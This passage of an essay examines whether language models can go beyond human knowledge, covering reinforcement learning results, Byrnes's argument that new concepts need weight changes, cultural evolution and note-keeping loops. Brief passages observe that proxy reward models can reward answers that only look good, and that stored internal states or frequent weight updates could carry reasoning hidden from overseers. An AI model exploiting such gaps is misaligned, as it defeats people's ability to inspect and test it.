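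Qu tested this on three small models with two simple operations. One moves the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying both in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then helped only one model, which had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. A hundred worked examples gave the other two a few successes, and after that they improved a lot too. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that training did not teach a model to combine skills unless it had already seen some combinations.

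Cai and colleagues used the same principle on mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they showed a model worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each problem, models trained this way scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the base models, while models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored about half a point lower than the base models. The improvement needed a teacher, though, so it doesn't show that a model can surpass its teachers by itself.

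These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which train for much longer in runs that outsiders can't examine. They show that reinforcement learning can take a model past its starting point if the model has some success or partial credit to learn from, but not how often this happens in a large commercial training run.

The dispute may also matter less for uncheckable ideas than it appears. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, and a random player has a tiny chance of playing a brilliant game, but nobody would say that the untrained network already knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues accept that enough random text would also contain a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

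But pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. Suppose a base model proposes 256 treatments for a disease, and one of them works, but doctors can't tell which. A trained model that proposes the working treatment first has given them something the base model did not, even if training only made an existing answer more likely and the doctors still can't check it.

### Games supply a perfect score at no cost

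Training can make that answer more likely, however, only if there is some way to check that it is right. This is the main objection to drawing conclusions from games. The rules of Go determined the winner of each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games without error and at almost no cost. Most fields have no such test. A drug trial takes years, and researchers cannot release an engineered microbe into the ocean millions of times to learn its effects.

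Reinforcement learning for language models has the same limitation. *SARL* (2026) describes the method's success as largely tied to tasks with objective answers and automatic checkers. For open-ended work, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores instead. This proxy checker can reward an answer that only looks good.

Perhaps a model could develop its judgement on problems that can be scored perfectly and then apply it elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) points out that most research on this kind of training trains and tests models in fields with checkable answers, so it reveals little about other fields. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but they did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. If skills transfer poorly from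 one programming problem to another, we should not assume that they will transfer from mathematics to ecology.

The objection is weaker in fields that keep good records. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict patients' outcomes from ten million hospital records. The predictions can be scored against the recorded outcomes with almost no extra work, much as a game of Go can be scored by its rules, although the records contain errors. The model might learn to predict complications better than any doctor, and a doctor who received one of its warnings would be in the same position as the chess player.

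But records cover only what people have already done. Medical records can show how patients did on existing drugs, but not how those patients would have done on a drug the model has just invented.

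## The view that new insight needs learning that changes the model itself

AlphaGo Zero got better at Go because its weights kept changing, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong in March 2026 that this is a serious limit. He thinks such a model can use the concepts it learned in training very well, but can't develop a body of new concepts and build on it, however many notes it keeps.

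If Byrnes is right, a model in use might surprise people with new combinations of known ideas, but it would not invent a science they cannot follow. He warned against concluding that language models are stupid, or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent the kind of learning he has in mind eventually.

### Learning and keeping track

Byrnes's examples of real learning are the human brain over a lifetime, AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari video games. Each has a way of choosing what to do next and a rule that permanently changes its inner settings so that it does better in future. Each can start from very little, improves the longer it runs, and discovers things nobody showed it.

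He thinks that people who discuss continual learning in language models often have a smaller problem in mind. They notice that a model loses track of information, so they propose a longer context window or better notes. But no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between, and no context window would turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

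A reader asked whether storing new facts in a database and looking them up would count as learning. Byrnes answered by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who has a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man looks up a safety rule about laser pulses, but he doesn't know what a laser is, and the entry on lasers is full of other words he doesn't know. He would need years of study, which would change his brain. The reader objected that language models already understand a great deal. Byrnes agreed, and said this is why we rarely see them flounder as the man does, but his claim is about fields that nobody has invented yet.

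### Why imitating a learner does not produce one

Language models start out by imitating text that people wrote. Since people can learn, a good enough imitation of them might include the ability to learn.

Byrnes imagines training a Transformer to predict each move a deep Q network makes while learning the Atari game Breakout. The network starts with random moves and improves over a million steps. The Transformer's weights are then fixed, and it plays by itself. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it found strategies far better than any in its training data.

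Byrnes thinks a Transformer trained to imitate a deep Q network as it learns could not, in practice, reproduce that learning. The deep Q network improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The Transformer, with its own weights fixed, would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the deep Q network's learning algorithm among them, but training a Transformer searches only among the things a Transformer can do in a forward pass. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to learn what millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead to is to run them, which is no longer imitation.

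He makes an exception for short stretches of learning, because research from 2022 suggests that reading a text can have the same effect on a model as a few small changes to its weights. He also thinks a model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or after a month of studying category theory, an established branch of mathematics. But he thinks it could not imitate Joe as he spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

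Byrnes argues that researchers who claim to have trained Transformers to learn how to learn, using records of other programs' learning, are confusing this with learning the strategies those programs found. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned your friend's strategy, not how to learn. A fair test would train the model on records that end well before the original program stopped improving, then check whether the model got past that point. One reader offered a paper in which the model seemed to overtake the program it learned from, but conceded after questions from Byrnes that they had misread the graph.

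Another reader posted a small program that comes closer to passing the test. It imitated a method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Its training records covered 50 steps, and it kept learning until step 100. But the method needs little more than a running tally for each machine, which in Byrnes's terms is keeping track of information. The program was also not a Transformer.

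### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes uses a second thought experiment to argue that written notes cannot replace changes to the weights. It concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that turn one vector into another).

1. Train a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it.
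2. Put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and let it write as many notes as it likes.
3. Ask it tricky questions that the textbooks do not answer directly, and see whether it can take the subject further.

Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without otherwise turning it. To follow this definition, a reader has to know first what a matrix is and then how it acts on a vector. Most sentences in the textbook connect one unfamiliar concept to another.

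A model has only a fixed number of layers in which to make these connections. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for the current token and earlier ones. If the seventh layer has built the concept of a matrix by the 12th token, the fourth layer cannot use that result at the 72nd. Each pass therefore has to rebuild the concepts from the lowest layer, and may run out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors.

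Byrnes doesn't think the model can get around this by writing notes. At the end of the pass the model writes one token. Its weights have not changed, so on the next pass it reads the textbook "with fresh eyes" and has the same number of layers in which to understand it. The notes only make the textbook longer, and the textbook probably explained matrices well enough already. Byrnes claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, within one forward pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra. He doesn't think it would help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed parts of the subject in the 19th century.

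A student with the same books would find them just as baffling at first. After a few weeks they would start to make sense to her, because her brain had changed. Her notes would make sense too, but only because she had been learning while she wrote them. If she could send the notes back to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

Byrnes accepts that a model can follow rules mechanically without understanding the concepts behind them. For example, a textbook gives a rule for finding how much the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches its eigenvectors. The first step is to add the numbers on the main diagonal, which gives 4. The second is to multiply those numbers and subtract the product of the other two, which gives 3. The last is to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0, which gives 1 and 3. A model that knew only school algebra could follow these steps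 one at a time without any idea of what an eigenvector is. Byrnes's prediction is about harder things, such as noticing that a problem about a vibrating bridge calls for eigenvectors, or inventing the rule.

### A hundred years in a sealed box

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes asks what would happen if we sealed such a country off from the world, gave it a virtual environment, and opened it after the equivalent of 100 years. If the geniuses were like human ones, we would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy.

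He does not think language models with fixed weights could produce this, even with an extremely long context window. He thinks they could not understand a textbook from an entirely new field, so they could not build on the textbooks they would have to write for one another. He thinks future models might do as well as people if we opened the box after one minute, since people cannot learn much in a minute either.

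Byrnes also believes that a closed system of language models, training on its own output, could not produce useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. So he thinks changing the weights is necessary, but not every way of doing it would work. He treated the claim about closed systems as a separate question in the discussion and did not defend it.

His argument is about concepts that are new to the model, but a concept the model already has can still be new to people. Reinforcement learning can put such a concept into a model's weights before anyone uses the model, as it did with AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. So even if he is right, a finished model might give advice that people cannot check, but it could not build a new science on that advice while its weights stayed fixed.

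### What his critics replied

The main critic in the discussion pointed out that the limit on layers applies to one pass at a time. Each time a model writes a token, the top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer. A model could use many passes to work out what a matrix is and then write a clear explanation. Its lower layers might take in that explanation quickly, leaving the higher layers free to work on eigenvectors.

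The critic added that a model stores its intermediate results for each token it has read, and later passes can use them. By the full stop at the end of a good explanation, even the lower layers may hold a rich representation of the new concept, which would affect later passes much as a change in the weights would. Training to predict ordinary documents might even encourage this, because writers often introduce a term and then keep using it.

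Byrnes repeated that an explanation in the notes is only more text. Another reader raised a similar doubt, arguing that the lowest layers' stored results hold little because those layers have done almost no processing, and that everything from higher layers has to pass through the choice of one token at a time. The critic agreed with this description but thought models might manage despite these limits.

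So they agree about how the model works but disagree about how many layers it needs to absorb a new concept from a good explanation. If it needs only a few, it could build several new concepts on top of one another. Byrnes doesn't estimate how many layers linear algebra would take, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement.

The critic also argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations for its own use. It might learn which analogies work best for its own lower layers, explain the same thing in several ways, and notice when an explanation had failed. This would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Byrnes's general answer is that reinforcement learning, like imitation, cannot teach a model to be a real learner. But he did not reply to this proposal, and his argument about Breakout doesn't address it very well,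 because a model that writes millions of tokens does not have to fit all its learning into one pass.

He also did not answer the critic's point that AI research may not need such new concepts. The critic noted that statistics, deep learning and the other fields it draws on already have well-developed ideas, and that many improvements are probably still possible within them. The critic wasn't sure that Byrnes would disagree. If models can do most AI research with existing concepts, they might find the better learning algorithm that Byrnes expects somebody to invent, so the limit he describes could be real but temporary.

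Another reader asked whether the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have wrongly ruled out programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Those tasks involve some learning, since a programmer has to learn unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had spent a century reading code day and night could do them without learning anything new, and that models have read at least that much. This may well be true, but it makes his view harder to test, because someone can say of anything a model achieves that it only recombined things it had read.

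In a related discussion, a researcher who had long argued that learning within the context window is not enough said that this view had made their predictions worse. They now lean towards betting that small changes, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, will be enough.

Byrnes cites some evidence from experience. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. People who do highly original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models also do worse on private codebases with many unusual, interdependent parts. This evidence fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that models are worse at what they have practised less. He adds that mathematicians had not seen models come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared six months later, and mathematicians had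 learned so little from it that it is hard to say whether it contains such a framework.

### Learning from what is in the context window

In March 2026 Byrnes said nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. The closest large test is *CL-bench* (2026), which has 1,899 tasks that depend on information in an accompanying document. Experts wrote the documents to contain information that models would not have learned in training, using invented facts, altered versions of existing knowledge, and specialised or very recent material.

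Strong models solve fewer than 30% of the tasks, according to *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), and their wrong answers often look plausible until someone checks the details. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect. But *CL-bench* also attributes some failures to poor reasoning over long texts and to models not following instructions, which could happen even when a task contains no new concepts. The successes are also hard to interpret, because a made-up tax code may be entirely new to a model and still use only familiar ideas such as income and exemption. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers could sort the tasks by how many unfamiliar concepts depend on one another and check whether the success rate drops sharply as that number rises.

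*Learning to Learn from Context* suggests that the weakness comes from training. Models are trained on many long documents, but mainly to predict the text, with little practice in using it to answer questions. The paper proposes training them to do this with altered versions of public documents. If such training raised scores a lot, the limit would seem less likely to be a permanent feature of fixed weights.

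Models can also learn new rules by experiment. Researchers at ARIA, a British government research agency, built a team of AI agents called Albert and put it in five simulated worlds, each with hidden laws quite unlike those on Earth. The worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that leading models had become much better at finding the laws over the previous six months, although results varied a lot between models and worlds.

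These results count against the idea that models can only find what was in their training data. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because a strange law may not need a new concept. If gravity fell off with the cube of distance instead of the square, anyone who knew the ordinary law could write down the new one. In a separate test on mixing alloys, ARIA tried more elaborate versions of Albert, including some with a long-term memory for strategies, and found almost no automatic benefit. That fits Byrnes's low opinion of notes, though one memory design on one task is limited evidence.

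### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Removing linear algebra from modern text would be hard, because so much science and engineering uses it. Old text is easier to use, since nobody in 1900 wrote about digital computers. Asking a modern model to pretend it lives in 1900 is not a good substitute for training on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

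Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1931. They also showed example programs in Python, a modern programming language, to a series of models trained on such text, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and its weights stayed fixed.

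The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions.

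This is probably the closest anyone has come to Byrnes's experiment, and the result is mildly in his favour. But the models were given a handful of example programs rather than a textbook, and they are small by current standards. Their training text was also poor, because software had to read it from scanned pages. In a separate test, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Some automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Tests on larger models would be more informative. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer, and estimated that enough old text exists to train one that matches the original ChatGPT. In September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-weight model among the largest of its kind.

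Another problem is that later knowledge can leak into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. The 1930 model can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measured how unlikely a model rated the description of each event, and whether it could recall the event when prompted. If a model meant to be trained only on text up to 1913 can name something that happened in 1950, its training text contained later material. The test works well for wars and elections, but it could easily miss a footnote that hints at a later scientific theory.

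### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis calls this the Einstein Test and offers it as a test of human-level intelligence.

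One of his colleagues, Zahavy (2026), thinks language models would fail the test. In *LLMs can't jump*, he argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by looking for patterns, and had to leap to its axioms because deduction only starts once there are axioms. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. Unlike Byrnes, he wants models that can simulate the physical world and connect their ideas to something like sense experience. If a language model failed the test, we would not know which of them was right about the reason.

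A pass would be more informative, but how informative would depend on the details. If the system passed with fixed weights, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. His view allows for a pass by a system that changed its weights as it worked, and the test as reported does not specify whether this is allowed. The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a good collection of physics up to 1911 would already contain one of the most important steps. But he published it in German, so a model trained only on English text might have to rediscover it.

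Physicists would also recognise general relativity if a model produced it. The test could show that a model can make a great discovery, but not whether people could check a theory no one had seen before.

### Writing new knowledge into the weights

If understanding has to be in the weights, developers could try to put it there while a model is in use. The simplest way is to train the model on each new document or experience. Some already do something similar. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has updated one of its models as often as every five hours, using data from people working with it.

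The traditional difficulty is that a neural network often loses old skills when it learns new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of this research, argues that this problem is smaller than it once seemed, because large models that have already learned from a lot of text forget much less than small ones. Developers now train large models in several very different stages, which would not work if the models forgot as much as small ones do. It says the harder problem is getting models to use what they have learned to learn the next thing faster, as a mathematician does.

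There is some evidence for this view in small models. *Nothing from Something* (2026) studied whether models similar to GPT-2 could arrive at the concept of zero. It found that training on language first could help a model learn new mathematical concepts faster. The researchers wonder whether the model carries over something like the word "nothing" but have not tested this.

A method called LoRA updates a model with less computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to the whole grid as the product of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Together these contain only about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. However, LoRA can only make fairly simple changes.

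In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which skips most of the training. A second network reads a document and directly produces the small addition, estimating what training on the document would have produced. A reader put this to Byrnes as a sign that language models were catching up with human learning. He called such ideas cool but said they were not real learning in his sense. One reason, his own argument suggests, is that the second network also has fixed weights and a limited number of steps, so a textbook full of unfamiliar concepts might be just as hard for it. Byrnes did not answer another reader who asked whether much larger additions, perhaps as big as the model itself, would make a difference.

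Context distillation trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with the document in its context window. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as an effective way to move skills from the context window into the weights. But it can only move what the model could already do with the document in context. If a model cannot make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its context window, as Byrnes predicts, context distillation would have little skill to move into the weights.

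Test-time training avoids this problem because the model keeps training on a text while it reads. Each chapter changes the weights a little, so the model is better prepared for the next one, as Byrnes's student is. In one version, called E2E-TTT, developers train the model beforehand so that these small changes will be useful. This is closer to what Byrnes wants, but learning to predict a textbook well is still different from discovering something new.

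Researchers could compare these methods directly with notes. They could take a model that had never seen linear algebra, put the textbooks in one copy's context window, train another copy on them, and ask both the same hard questions. Byrnes's view predicts that the trained copy would do much better. If the two did about equally well, the case for changing the weights would be much weaker. The essay on continual learning gives a reason to doubt that discovery requires such learning. Language models appear to have had new insights even though a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than they do.

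Changing a model's weights makes the model harder to supervise, because nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way they can read a file of notes. Developers also do most of their safety testing before release, so if the weights change every few hours, the results soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

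## The view that written notes, tools and many copies are enough

The student in Byrnes's example has to change her brain to learn linear algebra, but she does not have to invent it, because several generations of mathematicians already did and wrote down what they found. Modern science, too, was built by many people with ordinary brains, who tested ideas, kept the ones that worked and passed them on.

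Some researchers think that language models can accumulate knowledge while their weights stay fixed. A model would write notes, test its ideas with tools and share its results with many copies of itself, and each new model would start with the previous model's notes. If they are right, what one model can do in one session is weak evidence of what the whole system could eventually do.

### Knowledge that no one person could invent

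In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people can live almost anywhere because they learn from one another, and that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. To survive a winter on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, for example, a person has to sew caribou-skin clothing, build a snow house, carve a lamp that burns seal fat and hunt seals at their breathing holes.

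In 1846 the ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island, with two ships, a large library and three years' supply of food. The men had about two years to learn to live off the island, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect, since Franklin had far more men to feed and their tinned food may have given them lead poisoning.

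The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, for example, lost such knowledge when an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew the most. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and reintroduced them. According to Boyd and colleagues, the survivors remembered that these things had existed but could not work out how to make them.

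Richerson and Boyd (2020) conclude in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that a population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce things that no genius could invent alone. One of their examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who skips a step won't notice the danger. The traditional recipe is accumulated knowledge that the cook cannot check, but following it is safer than relying on the cook's own judgement.

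None of this refutes Byrnes, because people's brains also changed as they learned, in every generation. The human evidence shows that accumulating knowledge is powerful, but not that notes would be enough for a model that can't learn in his sense.

### Do more minds help?

Developers can run many copies of a model, so it matters whether knowledge accumulates faster in a larger group. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that it does, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, but these gradually disappeared from the archaeological record.

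In Henrich's model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary along a bell-like curve with spread β and a longer tail on the high side. So a few lucky people do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. Skill rises over time if ln N + 0.577 is greater than α/β. This requires at least 84 learners if α is five times β, and at least 616 if α is seven times β. A population that shrinks from 1,000 to 200 would therefore keep the easier craft and slowly lose the harder one.

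Researchers dispute both the history and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review that found that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, discusses the concern that the result depends on the shape of the curve and on the assumption that people copy the very best. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that data on hunter-gatherers' tools fit a different explanation, in which people add parts to make a tool more efficient. They think complex culture is more likely to produce dense populations than the other way round. Defenders of the model reply that its critics ignore evidence linking population size to rates of innovation.

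The 2019 paper also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes over several generations. Those who could study two or four earlier planes had better examples to copy, but their planes flew no farther as the generations passed. Those who could study only one earlier plane improved about as much as people working alone. The researchers suspect that too many examples overwhelmed people's working memory.

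This dispute is about whether more people make accumulation faster, not whether accumulation is valuable. But it is a reason not to assume that a million copies will learn a thousand times faster than a thousand copies. In Henrich's formula, that increase only doubles ln N. Copies of one model may also have similar ideas, which would make β small. However, computers copy files perfectly, so models lose nothing in transmission, though a reader can still misunderstand what a file says.

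### The parts of a loop

*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives four conditions for culture to accumulate: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change from them, it improves performance, and the process repeats. Even homing pigeons can meet these conditions. In one experiment, a pigeon that knew a route home flew it with a partner that did not, and the researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. After five generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had flown without replacements. But the pigeons could only get closer to a straight line home, whereas human inventions keep leading to new problems to work on.

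For AI models it helps to divide the loop more finely. Suppose several copies of a model are trying to develop a glue that holds underwater:

1. One copy proposes a change to the best recipe so far.
2. A laboratory robot tests the new glue by joining two metal plates, soaking them for a day and measuring the force it takes to pull them apart.
3. The copy selects the new recipe if it held better than the old one, and otherwise rejects it.
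4. It stores the recipe, the measurement and the conditions of the test in a shared file.
5. A week later another copy retrieves the entry.
6. That copy reuses the recipe as the starting point for its own changes.

If no copy proposes anything new, the recipe never changes. If no copy tests the recipes, the file fills up with plausible ones and nobody knows which work. If the copies test recipes but do not select among them, they are as likely to build on a weak glue as on a strong one. The recipes will still change over time, as popular first names do, but they will not get better.

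Without a way to store what it learns, every copy of a model starts again from what it learned in training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes most animals as being in roughly this position. The members of a generation take billions of learning steps during their lives, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die.

A good note is useless to a copy of the model that can't find it among a million others. And if copies only repeat what they retrieve, progress stops after one improvement. Researchers gave meerkats hard-boiled eggs, and pups learned from adults to eat them, but Mesoudi and Thornton point out that the tradition did not develop further.

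The amount that each generation can pass on also matters. Pope argues that if this amount is fixed, every generation gets the same head start. Learning builds up across generations only if each can pass on more than the last. A context window of fixed size has this limitation, but a model can search a store far larger than its window and read only the entries it needs.

### How errors build up

A loop stores mistakes as well as discoveries. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 stored results, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each result instead has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is about 99%.

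If each result has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right falls below one half at 69 results. At 0.9999, it takes about 6,900. So a loop whose results are a hundred times less likely to be wrong can build on about a hundred times as many of them before at least one is probably wrong.

Real errors are often not independent. If all 100 results came from one instrument, they may be right or wrong together. The chance that all of them are right could then be as high as 99%, but a fault in the instrument would make them all wrong. A conclusion can also be right when a result behind it is wrong, because other evidence may support the conclusion.

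How far a loop can go depends largely on the test step, because it determines how many mistakes get into the store. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, and a test catches 99% of the wrong ones without rejecting any that are right, about one stored result in 10,000 will be wrong. If the only test is to have another copy of the same model read the proposal, that copy may overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the first. If it misses half of the mistakes, about one stored result in 200 will be wrong, and the chance that 100 stored results are all right is only about 60%.

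A loop can also correct its store later. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that scientists remove wrong ideas from their textbooks, so the next generation learns from better textbooks. He thought the models available in January 2025 had nothing comparable. A model that edits its own notes can now do something similar, but when it deletes a wrong entry, it also has to check any entries that relied on it.

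Byrnes also distinguishes judging an idea by new evidence from judging whether it makes sense. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no proof assistant and no new data. They would rely only on their sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice. Law, economics and military strategy have no perfect test like those in chess and formal proof, so a loop in those fields would depend much more on the model's own sense of what is plausible.

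Byrnes accepts that language models have some of this sense. He imagines a cynic objecting that people have made no real progress for 50 years in the fields without a clear test, so perhaps human judgement isn't worth much there either. Byrnes replies that this objection has some truth but is much too strong.

### What tools add

An experiment can add information that was in neither a model's weights nor anything people have written. Before the robot pulled the plates apart, nobody knew how much force the new glue would bear. A program's output, by contrast, follows from its code and input, but running the program can still produce an answer that nobody knew and that the model could not have worked out on its own.

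How much a model learns this way depends on which experiments it chooses. Suppose there are a million possible explanations of why the glue fails. A test with two possible results can rule out at best half of the remaining explanations, so 20 perfectly chosen tests could find the right one (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). Testing the explanations one at a time would take about half a million tests on average.

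Byrnes compares new evidence to fuel, and the ability to judge ideas to the engine and steering wheel. He doesn't think we could measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting the new datasets it has collected. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds the data he needs in published papers that nobody has analysed well. If this is common, keeping a model out of laboratories would slow it down less than one might expect.

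People can repeat the glue test with two metal plates, but that doesn't show whether the glue will poison fish after ten years in a harbour. Judging that may depend on many earlier results in the store.

### Readable notes

A loop can keep its knowledge in notes that people can read, in stored internal states that they can't read, or in the weights of the next model. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes will replace weight changes for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories, such as the language a company prefers, to keep in its context window, and longer documentation to look up when needed.

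The essay gives the example of a model with a context window of a million tokens. If a task needs half of it, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which would start with those memories, compress them and gain perhaps another 50 days.

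The essay also tries to explain why people need to change their brains to learn while models might not. A person can hold only about ten things in mind at once and has to store everything else in long-term memory, while a model can have several books in its context window. This explains how a model could keep track of a great deal, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question of whether the model could understand a book about an entirely new field. The essay concedes that notes give a model more information, not more intelligence, and that real gains in intelligence require the next model.

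The essay argues that current notes are poor because writing useful ones is difficult. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill by having one copy do a task and write notes, giving the notes to another copy with a new task, and rewarding the results of both. Some of the new tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. The developers would also penalise long notes, which might lead the model to write densely and make the notes hard for people to read.

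If the notes stay readable, a person who doubts a conclusion can look up the results it rests on, then the results those rest on, and repeat any test that looks suspicious. But there may be too many notes for people to read. If a million copies each wrote 1,000 tokens a day, or about 750 words, more than 6,000 people would have to read full time to keep up. An inspector who wants to check one plan can skip most of this, but only if the notes record which results the plan relied on.

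### Stored internal states

A developer could save the intermediate results a model computes as it reads and load them in a later session, so the model starts from these instead of a written summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines written memories becoming denser until they are an abstract pattern of this kind.

Such a pattern could preserve details that a summary leaves out. But people can't read the argument in it, and a chain of sessions linked this way could continue hidden reasoning for much longer than one forward pass allows. Researchers could still run the model with and without the saved state and compare its answers. If the model recommended a different drug after loading the state, they would know that something in the state had caused the change, but not whether it justified the change.

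### The weights of the next model

Developers can also train a model on what its predecessor found. In a discussion with Byrnes, one reader imagined a million copies of a future Claude model each gaining a week's experience, which its developer would use to train the next model a month later. The reader argued that humanity advanced in much the same way, with each generation learning what it could and giving the next a better start. On this view, it may not matter much that a single model can't learn throughout its life as a person does.

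A million weeks is about 19,000 years, but the copies would not learn as much as people could in that time. They would all work during the same week, so none of them could use a result that took a month to get, and many might make the same discovery.

Byrnes had a different objection. He said that training a model on everything it had written would make it more and more confident in the answers it already favoured, but not smarter. Another reader pointed out that this depends on how developers choose the training text. If they take a very large and fair sample of the model's output, training on it changes nothing, because the model already predicts its own output as well as possible. If they favour the model's likelier answers, it does become more confident, and Byrnes agreed.

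For example, suppose a model gives one explanation 60% of the time and another 40%, so the odds are 3 to 2. If the sampling method squares the odds and the model is then trained on the samples, it will give the first explanation 69% of the time. After a second round the figure will be 84%, and after a third it will be 96%, so the model becomes almost certain without seeing any new evidence.

Byrnes thought it might work slightly better if the copies spent some time working out what was true and passed on only their written conclusions. But some of the conclusions would be wrong, and training would build these mistakes into the weights. These would lead the next model to make more mistakes, and in the long run he expected the models to get "dumber and dumber".

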